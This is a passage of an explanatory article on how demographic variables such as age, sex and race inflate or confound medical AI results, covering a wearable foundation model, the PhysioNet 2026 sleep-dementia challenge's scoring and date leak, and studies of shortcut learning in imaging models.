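### Thirty-one comparisons from one wearable model

*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Google, reports the largest comparison of this kind. The researchers trained a model called SensorFM on more than a trillion minutes of data from the watches and fitness bands of five million people, then used it to predict 35 facts about 13,985 others. Four of these were age, height, weight and body-mass index (BMI). For the other 31, they ran a baseline with age, sex, BMI and race.

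The sensors beat the baseline on 24 of the 31. (The paper's text puts it at 24 of 30, but its table lists 31.) The AUCs for five of the tasks show how much the gap varied:

| Task | Demographics | Sensors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes medication for depression or anxiety | 0.594 | 0.819 | 0.826 |
| Insulin resistance | 0.717 | 0.761 | 0.763 |
| High blood pressure | 0.762 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.701 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
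| Pre-diabetes | 0.731 | 0.704 | 0.707 |

The model looks slightly better than the demographic baseline at detecting high blood pressure, and substantially better at detecting who takes psychiatric medication. Without the baseline, a reader might think the model was about equally good at both.

Three of the baseline's seven wins were on scores that estimate a person's future risk of heart disease. The formulas for these scores include age and sex, so the baseline already had some of the inputs used to calculate them.

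On five tasks, including the last two in the table, the combined model did worse than demographics alone. The sensors may still have been informative, because a model with 50 sensor measurements and few cases can easily fit chance patterns. Only about 35 people had cardiovascular disease and about 86 had pre-diabetes. The differences were also smaller than the typical variation from fold to fold.

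Whether SensorFM beat the demographic baseline could depend on how much data it was trained on. The researchers built four versions, each with about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data as the one before. For insulin resistance, their AUCs were 0.635, 0.641, 0.683 and 0.761, so only the largest version beat the demographic baseline's 0.717. When a model scores below a demographic baseline, the cause may therefore be a weak model rather than an uninformative signal.

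The largest version could also estimate age with an average error of 3.9 years, and its BMI estimates correlated at 0.81 with the real values. This probably explains why adding demographics to the sensors changed most scores so little. It also means that using only sensor data did not keep demographic information from the model. On most tasks it had access to something close to the baseline's main inputs, along with everything else the sensors recorded.

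### When a better measure of ageing looks like a diagnosis

A signal can also have incremental value without detecting any particular disease, and this limit applies to both the ECG and the wearable results. Date of birth is a rough measure of how much someone has aged. Two people of 65 may have very different hearts, muscles and sleep, and a signal that tracks these differences can improve on recorded age.

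Suppose each person has a "bodily age", which is their recorded age plus or minus a personal deviation. Recorded ages have a standard deviation of 8 years and the deviations 6, which makes 10 for bodily age. Suppose also that an illness becomes more common as the body ages, so that patients are on average 10 years older than healthy people in bodily age. Of those 10 years, 6.4 come from recorded age and 3.6 from the deviation. A scan that measures bodily age perfectly, and contains no other trace of the illness, would do better than recorded age in every comparison:

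| Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| Recorded age | 0.71 |
| The scan | 0.76 |
| The scan, among people of the same recorded age | 0.66 |

The scan has incremental value and still distinguishes patients from healthy people after perfect matching on age. It might help a doctor estimate someone's risk. But it would give equally high scores to people with any other illness that follows the same pattern, so the doctor could not use it to tell which illness a patient has.

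The pre-trained ECG network may have learned something of this kind. Its age estimates were off by 6.7 years on average, and some of that error may reflect the state of the heart. If a damaged heart produces an ECG typical of an older person, a network trained to estimate age would learn to detect the damage. That could help it predict heart attacks in ways the patient's date of birth could not, even if it could not recognise a heart attack in progress.

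A comparison group with other illnesses can help separate these possibilities. If a Parkinson's model gives equally high scores to people of the same age with arthritis or heart failure, it is probably detecting general frailty. This is worth checking because Narayanswamy and colleagues found that SensorFM's predictions for some apparently unrelated tasks, such as insulin resistance and depression, relied on overlapping parts of the model's internal representation. The two conditions may share real causes, or the sensors may be picking up poor health in general. A demographic-only baseline cannot distinguish between these explanations.

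## Can a benchmark be scored so that age alone earns nothing?

The organisers of the George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge 2026 changed their scoring to stop rewarding age after a formula that used only age took first place in the trial phase. The new scoring removes nearly all the credit for age, but the date of the sleep recording, which also has nothing to do with how the patient slept, then scored almost exactly as well as the best entry.

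### The trial phase

PhysioNet, a platform that shares medical recordings for research, runs a yearly prediction contest. In 2026, teams had to predict from one night's sleep whether a patient would later be diagnosed with cognitive impairment, which covers mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. The data came from polysomnography, the standard sleep-clinic test, which tracks brain waves, eye movements, breathing, heart rhythm and blood oxygen. Reyna, Weigle and colleagues report in the organisers' summary, *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies*, that poor sleep can double or triple the odds of mild cognitive impairment, so it was reasonable to expect the recordings to help.

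Teams also received each patient's age. According to the PhysioNet launch thread (2026), the trial phase used the ordinary AUC to compare patients diagnosed three to seven years after the sleep study with those who had no diagnosis and at least seven years of follow-up.

*The Age is a Strong Baseline*, by Nejedly, Jurak and Plesinger, gives their entire entry as "y = age / 100". A patient of 70 gets a score of 0.70, whatever the sensors recorded. The entry ranked first of 246 submissions, with an AUC of 0.817. The other teams could have used age too, so whatever they added to it did not help on the hidden patients. *NeuroAtlas* (2026), a comparison of models for reading brain waves, reports AUCs of only about 0.60 on the challenge's data, though probably for a different selection of patients.

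The organisers' launch message had asked teams to look for quirks like this in the data and the scoring. In April, replying to Ivan H (2026) in the forum thread *Scoring metrics for this year's challenge*, they added that they might already know about some quirks or have left them in on purpose. Because this was a trial, they could change the rules before awarding any prizes, which the ADHD-200 organisers could not do.

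### Comparing only people of similar age

The official phase began on 3 June 2026 with new labels, new data and new scoring. To be labelled positive, a patient now needed at least two qualifying diagnoses a week or more apart, the first one to six years after the sleep study. To be labelled negative, a patient had to have no such diagnosis at any time and at least six years of clinical visits after the study. Three hospitals supplied 6,600 training recordings, of which 498 (7.5%) were positive. A fourth hospital supplied the hidden validation patients, on whom teams could test their entries during the contest, and a fifth supplied the patients for the final test.

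The official ranking uses the age-conditioned AUC. It works like an ordinary AUC but counts only pairs whose ages differ by at most two years. If a is a patient's age and z is the model's score, it is

Pr(z of the positive patient > z of the negative patient, given that their a's differ by 2 or less)

with ties counting as half. (The formula in PhysioNet's *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies* has "≥" instead of ">". Read literally, that would give a perfect score to a model that rated everyone the same, so the scoring software presumably handles ties in the usual way.)

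This is a form of the age matching described earlier, except that each patient is compared with every healthy person of similar age instead of a single partner. It still needs patients and healthy people of similar ages. In the invented lung study at the start, no patient was within two years of any volunteer's age, so there would be no pairs to count.

Nejedly and colleagues write that a model using only age would score at chance under this measure. It would probably do slightly better, because risk rises with age even within a two-year gap. Suppose the odds of a diagnosis double with every five years of age, as the trial result roughly implies. In a pair of one positive and one negative patient, the positive one would then be older 57% of the time if they are two years apart and 53% of the time if they are one year apart. Averaged over all the pairs the measure allows, age alone would score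 about 0.54.

The same team, Nejedly and colleagues, combined age with 22 measurements of sleep in their official entry. They report an ordinary AUC of 0.770 but an age-conditioned AUC of 0.554, about what a model using only age might score. They conclude that their predictions still depended heavily on age. They don't take this as evidence that sleep recordings contain no information about future impairment, and one weak entry couldn't show that.

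### A reward for yes-or-no answers

The organisers added a second measure, the prevalence-based reward, for models that must output "yes" or "no" for each patient. It depends on p, the share of positives among training patients within two years of that patient's age.

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive patient | 1/p − 1 | −1 |
| Negative patient | −1 | 1/(1 − p) − 1 |

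At an age where p is 10%, a correct "yes" earns 9 points, a correct "no" earns 1/9 of a point, and either kind of mistake loses 1 point. Take 100 patients of that age, 10 of them positive. A model that always answers "yes" gains 10 × 9 = 90 points and loses 90, for a total of zero. A model that always answers "no" gains 90 × 1/9 = 10 points and loses 10, so it also scores zero.

The same thing happens at any other value of p. The average rewards are:

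- always "yes": p(1/p − 1) − (1 − p) = (1 − p) − (1 − p) = 0
- always "no": −p + (1 − p)(1/(1 − p) − 1) = −p + p = 0

This scoring also gives zero to more complex rules based on age alone. A model that flags everyone over 70, for example, gives all patients of the same age the same answer, so it scores zero at every age and overall.

The scoring subtracts 1 point for every answer, then adds 1/p for each positive patient classified correctly and 1/(1 − p) for each negative one, where p is the proportion of patients of the same age who are positive. The average score at a given age is therefore sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1. A model that correctly classifies 80% of positive patients and 70% of negative ones scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

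Detecting impairment earns many more points at ages where it is rare. At an age where 1% of patients are positive, a correct "yes" earns 99 points. PhysioNet (2026) listed detecting younger patients among the aims of the change. The drawback is that a few young patients can greatly affect the overall score, and p at those ages is estimated from very few training cases.

### When the zero fails

The calculation assumes that p, which comes from the training hospitals, also holds at the test hospital. If the true share of positive patients at some age there is q, always answering "yes" earns q/p − 1 on average, and always answering "no" earns (1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1.

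| True share (q), when p is 10% | Always "yes" | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.50 | −0.06 |

Differences of this size are plausible. The counts that Cha, Choi and Cho give for the three training hospitals in *Fusion of Age-Residualized Engineered Sleep Features with Raw EEG* work out to 6.5%, 9.8% and 16.3% positive, although age differences may explain some of that variation. At a hospital where the training data predicted 10% positive and the actual rate was 15%, a model that flagged everybody would score higher than any of the entries discussed below.

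The validation hospital seems to have been closer to the training data. In *Predicting Future Cognitive Impairment Using Whole-Night Sleep-Derived Outcomes*, Ehrlich, Bäcker and colleagues report one model with a reward of 0.008 and an F-measure of 0.000, which means it correctly flagged practically nobody. If it answered "no" for everyone, that reward implies that impairment was slightly rarer at this hospital than among training patients of the same ages, for example 6.5% instead of 7.2%. Flagging everyone would then have given a reward of about −0.10. The final test hospital could differ more from the training data.

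The age-conditioned AUC doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't use p.

### What the official entries scored

PhysioNet planned to release the final test scores in late September, but its *2026 News* (2026) had not announced any by 21 November. The scores below come from the validation hospital.

The entries differ a lot in design. Xu, in *Site-Aware Stacking for Cross-Center Cognitive Risk Modeling From Overnight Polysomnography*, combined several models built on demographics and sleep measurements. Cha and colleagues averaged a similar model with a small network trained directly on brain waves. Saini, Thanaviratananich and Araujo, in *Deep Learning of Multimodal Features Derived from Raw Polysomnography*, summarised each half-minute of sleep in 105 numbers and trained a network on the sequence. Fischer, Boehi and colleagues, in *Age-Residualized Physiological Biomarkers and Gradient-Boosted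 Trees for Predicting Cognitive Impairment from Polysomnography*, trained decision trees on 136 sleep measurements.

| Entry | Age-conditioned AUC | Ordinary AUC | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | 0.748 | 0.790 | 0.022 |
| Cha and colleagues | 0.736 | 0.835 | 0.172 |
| Ehrlich and colleagues, sleep summaries | 0.703 | not reported | 0.157 |
| Saini and colleagues | 0.696 | 0.758 | 0.125 |
| Fischer and colleagues, no age adjustment | 0.685 | 0.764 | 0.006 |
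| Nejedly and colleagues | 0.554 | 0.770 | 0.034 |

The new measure changes the ranking. By ordinary AUC, the entry from Nejedly and colleagues would have beaten two entries that did much better than it among people of similar age.

An entry with a high AUC can still earn a low reward, because the reward also depends on the cutoff for answering "yes". Xu's entry ranked patients well but was only 38.2% accurate, so it must have flagged most of them. Fischer and colleagues flagged too few, because their predicted risks rarely passed their cutoff of 50%. Cha and colleagues flagged the 10% of patients with the highest scores, which worked better.

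Small differences in the table mean little. Fischer and colleagues report a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.84 for their own age-conditioned AUC in a group of similar size from the training hospitals. Teams could submit up to ten official entries and report the best, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

Fischer and colleagues also tried adjusting for age. For 23 measurements that change with age, they calculated how far each patient was from the expected value for that age, and gave the model these differences alongside the original measurements. The ordinary AUC rose from 0.764 to 0.802, but the age-conditioned AUC fell from 0.685 to 0.669. This may be because a patient's age can be worked out from a measurement and its age-adjusted version together, so the adjustment may have supplied the information it was meant to remove. The team changed how it combined its trees at the same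 time, so this explanation isn't certain.

Cha and colleagues replaced the original measurements instead of adding to them, and blanked out the age column. Their age-conditioned AUC rose from 0.720 to 0.736. The ordinary AUC barely changed, from 0.836 to 0.835, which suggests that the model could still get much of the same information from the recordings.

### Why models did worse at a new hospital

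Models that worked directly on the raw signals often lost most of their advantage on the hidden patients. In the most striking case, Ehrlich and colleagues' raw-signal model had an age-conditioned AUC of 0.804 on held-out patients from the training hospitals but 0.612 at the validation hospital. A simple logistic regression on demographics and summaries of the night, such as the time spent in each sleep stage, rose from 0.662 to 0.703.

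Holding out whole hospitals during development gives a more realistic test. When Ehrlich and colleagues did this, the raw-signal model's internal score was only 0.634. But even this test can overstate how well a model will do at a new hospital. Williams reports in *Clinical Machine Learning Can Perform Well by Learning the Dataset* that raw-signal models scored 0.683 to 0.701 across the training hospitals but 0.501 to 0.556 on the hidden one, which is close to guessing.

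Nagaputra, Sheng and colleagues compared three systems by training on two hospitals and testing on the third (*Rank Inversion in PSG Model Selection under Leave-One-Site-Out Evaluation*). The system that scored highest in this test (0.662) scored lowest at the validation hospital (0.563). They had only 84 positive patients and warn against drawing general conclusions from three systems.

Some evidence still suggests that sleep itself matters. The model from Fischer and colleagues that scored 0.685 did not use age, sex or race as inputs, and it was tested at a hospital whose data were not used to train it. In *Integrating Sleep Foundation Model Representations and Digital Biomarkers*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues examined one measure of how unclear the sleep stage was when patients moved between stages. In 20,390 pairs of patients of similar age, the patient who later became impaired had the higher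 value 63.2% of the time. The same patients appear in many pairs, so this is weaker evidence than 20,390 independent pairs would be, but the measure was higher in impaired patients at all three training hospitals.

### The recording date

Williams also tested a model that used only the date of the sleep study. It ranked each hospital's recordings from oldest to newest and gave the newer ones a higher risk, without any training on the diagnoses. Its age-conditioned AUC was 0.799 across the training hospitals and 0.751 on the hidden validation patients. The best official entry scored 0.752.

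Newer recordings are more often positive because negative patients need six years of follow-up, not because the newer patients are sicker. Suppose a hospital's records end in December 2024, and two 70-year-olds had sleep studies in 2021. One develops dementia in 2023 and counts as positive. The other stays healthy but has only three years of later records, too few to count as negative, so the organisers leave that patient out. Every patient in the dataset with a study from 2019 onwards must therefore be positive.

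This can easily produce a score like the one Williams found. If half the positive patients were studied after the last possible date for a negative patient, date ranks that half above every negative patient. If the other half are spread over the earlier years in the same way as the negative patients, date ranks them above a negative patient half the time. The AUC is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

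Williams checked the explanation by removing the timing differences related to follow-up. In that analysis, the score for date fell from 0.690 to 0.527.

Comparing people of similar age doesn't fix this, since two 70-year-olds can have sleep studies ten years apart. PhysioNet had shifted each patient's dates by a random amount of up to a year in either direction to protect privacy, but that is too little to hide a gap of several years. The redesign may even have made date more useful. Under the trial rules, the latest possible positive study was three years before the end of the records and the latest possible negative one was seven years before, a gap of about four years. Under the official rules, the limits are one year and six years, a gap of about five.

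At least one high-scoring entry may have used this shortcut. The last step of Xu's program used the time when the database created each record, and Xu warns that this may reveal how the hospitals assembled the data. The program could skip that step if it ran out of time. Xu doesn't know whether it skipped the step, so how much of the 0.748 came from dates is unknown.

A model might also infer the date without being given it. Hospitals replace their equipment and software over the years, and the signals may show which version recorded them. This could explain why the raw-signal model from Ehrlich and colleagues did so well on new patients from hospitals in its training data and so much worse elsewhere, but they did not test this explanation.

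The simplest fix is to use only sleep studies done at least six years before the records end, for both positive and negative patients. This would exclude many of the 498 positive patients.

That would still leave other shortcuts. Negative patients must survive and stay with the same hospitals for six years, but a positive patient can die soon after diagnosis. Signs of serious heart or lung disease might therefore help separate the groups even if they had nothing to do with memory. Saini and colleagues raise a related concern, that the rule favours people with steady access to health care. Sex, race and body weight can also differ between people of the same age. Several entries used them, and Ehrlich and colleagues found that sex helped. A baseline with those variables and the recording date, scored by the age-conditioned AUC, would show how much they contribute.

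### Should a screening tool ignore age?

Age is a risk factor for dementia, and a doctor deciding whom to send for memory tests should consider it. The challenge also gave teams basic demographic data and invited them to use it. One can therefore argue that "age / 100" was a good answer in the trial phase, and that the new scoring penalises models for using accurate, useful information.

This is right about screening tools, but I think the organisers were right to change the ranking. The contest was meant to find out what a night of brain-wave recordings adds to what a clinic already knows. A clinic has its patients' ages, and can tell without the recordings that an 85-year-old is at higher risk than a 55-year-old. Ranking entries by ordinary AUC rewarded teams for predictions that could be made from age alone.

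The two aims need different measures. Suppose sleep signals have an age-conditioned AUC of 0.70, and age has its trial-phase AUC of 0.817. If the two are unrelated among people with the same label, the earlier formula for combining scores gives a combined AUC of about 0.85. That modest gain over age alone might be worthwhile for patients who are having a sleep study anyway. Showing it would require measuring how much the signals raise the ordinary AUC above that of age alone. The papers behind the table of official scores don't report age alone on the validation patients, so it is unclear whether even the 0.835 from Cha and colleagues is better than age alone.

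## Can a model use age, sex or race that it was never given?

A model can use age, sex or race that it was never given. In the sleep challenge, Cha and colleagues blanked out the age column and adjusted their sleep measurements for age, and their ordinary AUC still barely moved. Medical images can contain even more information about a patient's age and sex. But a model may not use this information, and a demographic-only baseline can't show whether it does.

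### Three facts and the test for each

| Fact | Test | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Age predicts the label | A demographic-only baseline | The people in the dataset |
| The input reveals age | A second classifier, trained to predict age from the input | The scans or recordings |
| The task model relies on age | An intervention, which changes the information about age or its link with the label | The task model |

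The baseline and the age classifier can't show that a task model relies on age, because neither test uses the task model. Suppose a hospital has two models for detecting fluid around the lungs. One measures the fluid on an X-ray. The other estimates the patient's age from the X-ray and gives older people higher scores. In the hospital's data, age alone predicts fluid with an AUC of 0.70, and a separate network can estimate age from the X-rays to within a few years. Both results would be the same whichever model the hospital checked.

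The hospital could tell the two models apart by testing them on patients among whom age and fluid are unrelated. The model that measures fluid would do about as well as before, and the model that estimates age would fall to 0.5.

Some negative results are also stronger evidence than others. If an X-ray really contained no trace of age, no model could get age from it. A demographic-only baseline of 0.5 is less reassuring, because a model can still use age to interpret other information, as in the earlier example of walking speed.

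### How much medical images reveal

Researchers have trained networks to predict demographics from many kinds of image. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) used X-rays from 1,296 patients with respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital and from two large public collections. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (Avci, Achara and colleagues, 2026) used three collections of brain scans. The largest study, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026), used 1.3 million slides of stained tissue from 257,322 patients in New York.

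| Study | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, chest X-rays | AUC 0.96 to 1.00 | AUC 0.72 to 0.95 (older or younger than about 60) | AUC 0.66 |
| Avci and colleagues, brain scans | Balanced accuracy 92% to 96% | Average error 2.7 to 5.2 years | Balanced accuracy 86% to 97% |
| Chen and colleagues, tissue slides, average across organs | AUC 0.83 | AUC 0.73 (six age groups) | AUC 0.66 (five categories) |

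The X-ray figure for race comes from the Michigan patients alone, only 9% of whom were Black. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) trained models on much larger X-ray collections, and their results imply an AUC of about 0.95. They note that expert radiologists can't recognise race from these images, or at least aren't trained to.

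The smallest age error in the table, 2.7 years, is the least impressive because it comes from a collection of young adults close in age, with an average of 29.1 and a standard deviation of 3.5 years. If their ages roughly follow a bell curve, guessing 29 for everyone would give an average error of about 2.8 years, so the network hardly improves on guessing. When Avci and colleagues tested that network on people with an average age of 75, its average error was 42 years.

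They also separated each brain scan into an image of the anatomy and a summary of the contrast, which depends on the scanner and its settings. Anatomy alone gave almost the same accuracy for predicting sex as the full scan. Contrast alone gave 71% to 81% accuracy, but this usually dropped to near 50% when the network was applied to another collection. Part of what a network learns about sex from a single collection may therefore be specific to how that collection was scanned.

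A classifier that predicts a demographic trait may also need a demographic baseline. Jabbour and colleagues' network predicted from X-rays whether patients had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. Age alone gave the same AUC, so the network had probably just found signs of age, such as bone density.

In the tissue study, the results varied greatly by organ. The AUC for sex was 0.970 in stomach tissue and 0.594 in the pancreas. Diagnoses might explain some of the high scores. In a group of breast samples dominated by fibroadenoma, a benign lump, 30.3% came from women aged 20 to 34, compared with only 10.2% of breast samples overall. A network that detected the lump could use it to predict that the patient was young. To check this, Chen and colleagues compared only samples with similar diagnoses. The AUC for age in breast tissue fell only from 0.882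 to 0.874.

The age scores may still be a little high. The researchers kept all of a patient's samples together when they split the data for sex and race, but not for age, so the network could have trained on other tissue from patients it was later tested on. They also stress that predicting demographics from a slide doesn't show that a diagnostic model uses that information.

### When a race classifier is predicting something else

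Race was much harder to predict from ultrasound videos of the heart. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022), a network trained at Stanford and tested at another hospital in California had an AUC of 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. The researchers suspected that the network's limited ability to predict race came from differences in age, sex and health between racial groups.

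They built training sets to test the idea, linking race and sex to different degrees. In the balanced set, half the white patients and half the others were men. In a skewed set, 80% of the white patients and 20% of the others were men. In the most extreme set, all the white patients were men and all the others were women. They did the same with age, using 65 as the dividing line.

The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 depending on the mix. At the top of the range, the network predicted race about as well as it did age or sex, so it was presumably predicting age or sex instead. The test patients must have had the same skew, because recognising men would not help to identify white patients if sex and race were unrelated in the test group.

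In the reverse experiment, varying the racial mix had little effect on the AUC, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 for sex and between 0.80 and 0.84 for age. The videos therefore seem to show age and sex directly, but race mostly through other characteristics.

A model that was never given race can probably infer it partly from signs of illness. A logistic regression that used only patients' recorded illnesses could distinguish white patients from others with an AUC of 0.62, similar to that of the network trained on videos from the same hospital. Chronic kidney disease, for example, appeared in the records for 41% of the studies of Black patients and 25% of those of white patients. A heart model that seems to rely on race may therefore be relying on signs of illness, some of which a doctor would want it to keep using. Duffy and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to other kinds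 of image.

### Why a model may not use the information it contains

Researchers often look for demographic information in a trained model by examining its features, the numbers it computes just before its diagnosis. They freeze the network and replace its final layer with a new one trained to predict race from those features. If this works, they say the network encodes race.

A network can encode race without using it to make its diagnosis. Suppose, for example, that a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, a and b, which are unrelated and follow bell curves with the same spread. Its disease score is a + b, while a − b is high in women and low in men. A new final layer could identify sex very well by calculating a − b. But the disease score is unrelated to sex, because the sum of two such numbers carries no information about their difference.

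Glocker and colleagues showed how little the test can prove by applying it to networks that could not have learned to use race. These are the AUCs for recognising white, Asian and Black patients in one X-ray collection:

| What the frozen network had learned from | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| X-rays of white patients only | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 to 0.79 |
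| Nothing (random settings) | 0.67 to 0.75 |

A network trained on everyday photographs can't have learned a link between race and lung disease, but race could be predicted from its features almost as well as from the disease model's. The information was in the X-rays, and most ways of processing an X-ray preserve some of it. Glocker and colleagues therefore reason that a model must encode race in order to use it, but may encode race without using it.

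They also looked at whether the features that separated patients by disease separated them by age, sex or race. The features clearly separated patients by age, but showed no obvious pattern for sex or race. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but warned that a visual check could miss a weak relationship.

### Breaking the link between sex and disease

A more direct test is to train a model on data where a shortcut works, then test it where the shortcut fails. Jabbour and colleagues did this for heart failure diagnosis. They picked training patients so that a characteristic such as sex matched the diagnosis perfectly, then tested the network on 111 patients among whom the two were unrelated.

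A low score on the new patients would not be enough to show that the network had used sex, because they might simply be harder to diagnose. The researchers therefore trained a second network on a similar number of patients without the skew, and tested it on the same people. They repeated the experiment with pneumonia in the two public collections:

| Data and diagnosis | Trained without the skew | Trained with sex matching the diagnosis |
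|---|---|---|
| Michigan, heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Skewing the data by age, race, body mass index, insurance or marital status also lowered the scores. The exception was pacemakers, which a network can easily detect on an X-ray. Matching pacemakers to heart failure didn't lower the AUC, but this may be because few patients had one, which made the estimate very uncertain.

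These experiments show that a network can rely on sex, but their design makes that unusually hard to avoid. If every training patient with heart failure is a woman and every other patient is a man, the labels "has heart failure" and "is a woman" are identical, and nothing in the data indicates which one the network should learn.

How easily a network can detect a characteristic also matters. Jabbour and colleagues blurred X-rays by two different amounts, so that the amount of blur correlated with the diagnosis. This let them vary how easy the shortcut was to detect without changing the patients. The correlation clearly harmed a network's diagnoses when the network could distinguish the two blurs with an AUC of 0.85 or 0.98, but did not clearly harm them when the AUC was 0.73. By the same logic, a network should be more likely to use sex than race as a shortcut wherever sex is easier to detect.

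The researchers also reduced the model's reliance on demographics. They first trained a network to detect pneumonia in data without the skew, then froze everything except its final layer and trained that layer on the skewed heart-failure data. When the skew was by age, the AUC on the new patients rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

Knopp and colleagues used a similar design to study narrowed leg arteries, with several degrees of skew. The model trained on balanced data did about equally well whatever the mix of men and women among the diseased test patients. They also compared the features of two models, one trained on balanced data and one on data where all the diseased people were men. In the main features, the distance between men and women was about three times as large in the skewed model (6.2 against 2.1), while the distance between ill and healthy people hardly changed (3.8 against 4.1).

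In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease on data in which most of the patients were of one sex and most of the healthy people were of the other, then tested them on data with the opposite pattern. This is a harsher test than removing the link between sex and disease, because a model that only recognised sex would do worse than chance.

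The networks became noticeably worse at diagnosing Alzheimer's when the researchers skewed the data by sex. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones, as expected if the networks were using sex as a shortcut. Performance dropped less when the researchers skewed the data by race, but there were too few Black participants to make that skew as strong.

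Achara and colleagues also tried to identify the brain regions that the model's shortcut relied on. They ranked regions by their importance to the ordinary Alzheimer's model, the skewed one, and a model that predicted sex or race. They then checked whether the regions that were more important to the skewed model than to the ordinary one were also more important to the demographic model. For sex, the correlations were 0.59 to 0.85. These figures are inflated because both sides of the comparison subtract the ordinary model's ranking, so three unrelated rankings would give a correlation of about 0.5. A test that allowed for this found a significant link in only three of the six comparisons.

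### Shortcut testing, step by step

Most real datasets are much less lopsided than these, and age may be a genuine risk factor for the disease. Brown and colleagues designed shortcut testing, the method behind the acne result described earlier, for such cases. For fluid around the lungs, the procedure was:

1. Build a network with a shared part that processes the X-ray and two output layers, known as heads. One head predicts fluid and the other predicts age.
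2. During training, each head's errors produce a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the shared part to reduce those errors. Multiply the age head's gradient by a chosen number. A positive number makes the shared part encode more about age, zero leaves an ordinary fluid model, and a negative number reverses the adjustments and removes information about age.
3. Repeat this with 25 different numbers and five random starting points for each, to get 125 models.
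4. Freeze each model and measure how well its features predict age. The error could range from about 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for always guessing the average.
5. Measure how much each model's rates of correct and false alarms change with the patient's age. This is the measure of unfairness.
6. Check whether the models that encode more about age are also more unfair.

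To test the method, the researchers made two altered versions of the training data. For the biased version, they preferentially dropped older patients without fluid and younger patients with it, which widened the average age gap between the two groups from 3.1 to 11.2 years. For the balanced version, they dropped patients until the groups had similar ages.

The table gives the results and those for acne. A positive correlation means that models encoding more about age were more unfair. The AUCs for age alone are rough estimates from the bell-curve formula, because the paper doesn't report this baseline.

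| Training data | Average age gap | Age alone (estimated AUC) | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original | 3.1 years | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Fluid, biased | 11.2 years | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Fluid, balanced | About 0 | 0.50 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | About 0.80 | 0.18 (not significant) |

The method detected the shortcut that the researchers had planted and found none in the balanced data. It also found a weak shortcut in the original data, where age alone would have scored only slightly above chance. For acne, it found no clear sign of a shortcut, although age alone would have scored much higher. A high baseline is therefore a reason to test whether a model relies on age, but it does not measure how much the model relies on it.

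The acne result is less clear-cut than the labels make it look. Its correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, though the two fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold for significance. The contrast with the 0.67 in the biased data is much more convincing.

Researchers can also use shortcut testing for race. Across altered versions of a model that detects an enlarged heart, Brown and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between how strongly a version encoded race and how unfair it was. Some of these versions were fairer than the original model and just as accurate.

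The method tests a way of training models, so it can't show whether one finished model used age for one patient. It also detects only reliance that makes errors more unequal, so it would miss a model that used age in a way that affected every group's error rate similarly.

### Does more encoding mean more unfairness?

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared many chest X-ray models trained with different settings. Models that encoded more about age, sex or race tended to have larger gaps between groups in the rate of missed disease, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82.

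This is weaker evidence of reliance than shortcut testing, because the researchers didn't change the encoding directly. A training setting could make a network encode more about age and, separately, make it worse at diagnosing young people. Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode demographics without using them.

The amount of demographic information a model encodes is also a poor guide to how much it relies on that information when the training data differ. Brown and colleagues compared models trained on balanced and biased data that predicted age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Among patients with the same true condition, the odds of being flagged changed by about 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data, and by about 47% in those trained on biased data.

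In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (November 2026), Askari and Golnari altered features from existing X-ray networks with a formula designed to stop any linear classifier from recovering sex, race or age. They then trained new diagnostic models on the altered features, and the rate at which the models called ill patients healthy varied less between age groups.

This suggests that the original models relied on something the formula removed, though not necessarily age itself. If old age and heart disease change an X-ray in similar ways, erasing the signs of age also erases some signs of disease. The formula can also leave behind information that a more flexible model could recover.

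### Does a wrong guess about age show that a model ignores it?

Researchers can ask general-purpose AI models directly for a patient's age and sex. Güler, Grieb and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave four such models X-rays of 65 broken hands. They asked for the type of fracture and the patient's age and sex, and repeated the question five times for each model. The models got the sex right 48.9% to 62.8% of the time, less than the 69.2% they would have got by always answering "male". Their age estimates were off by 13 to 18 years on average.

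The experiment doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that "fracture detection was not driven by incidental demographic visual cues." A model's features may contain much more than it can put into words when asked. The networks trained on everyday photographs couldn't have named a patient's race, but a new final layer could recover it from their features. A model could also respond to thin bones, which are more common in older people, without producing an accurate age.

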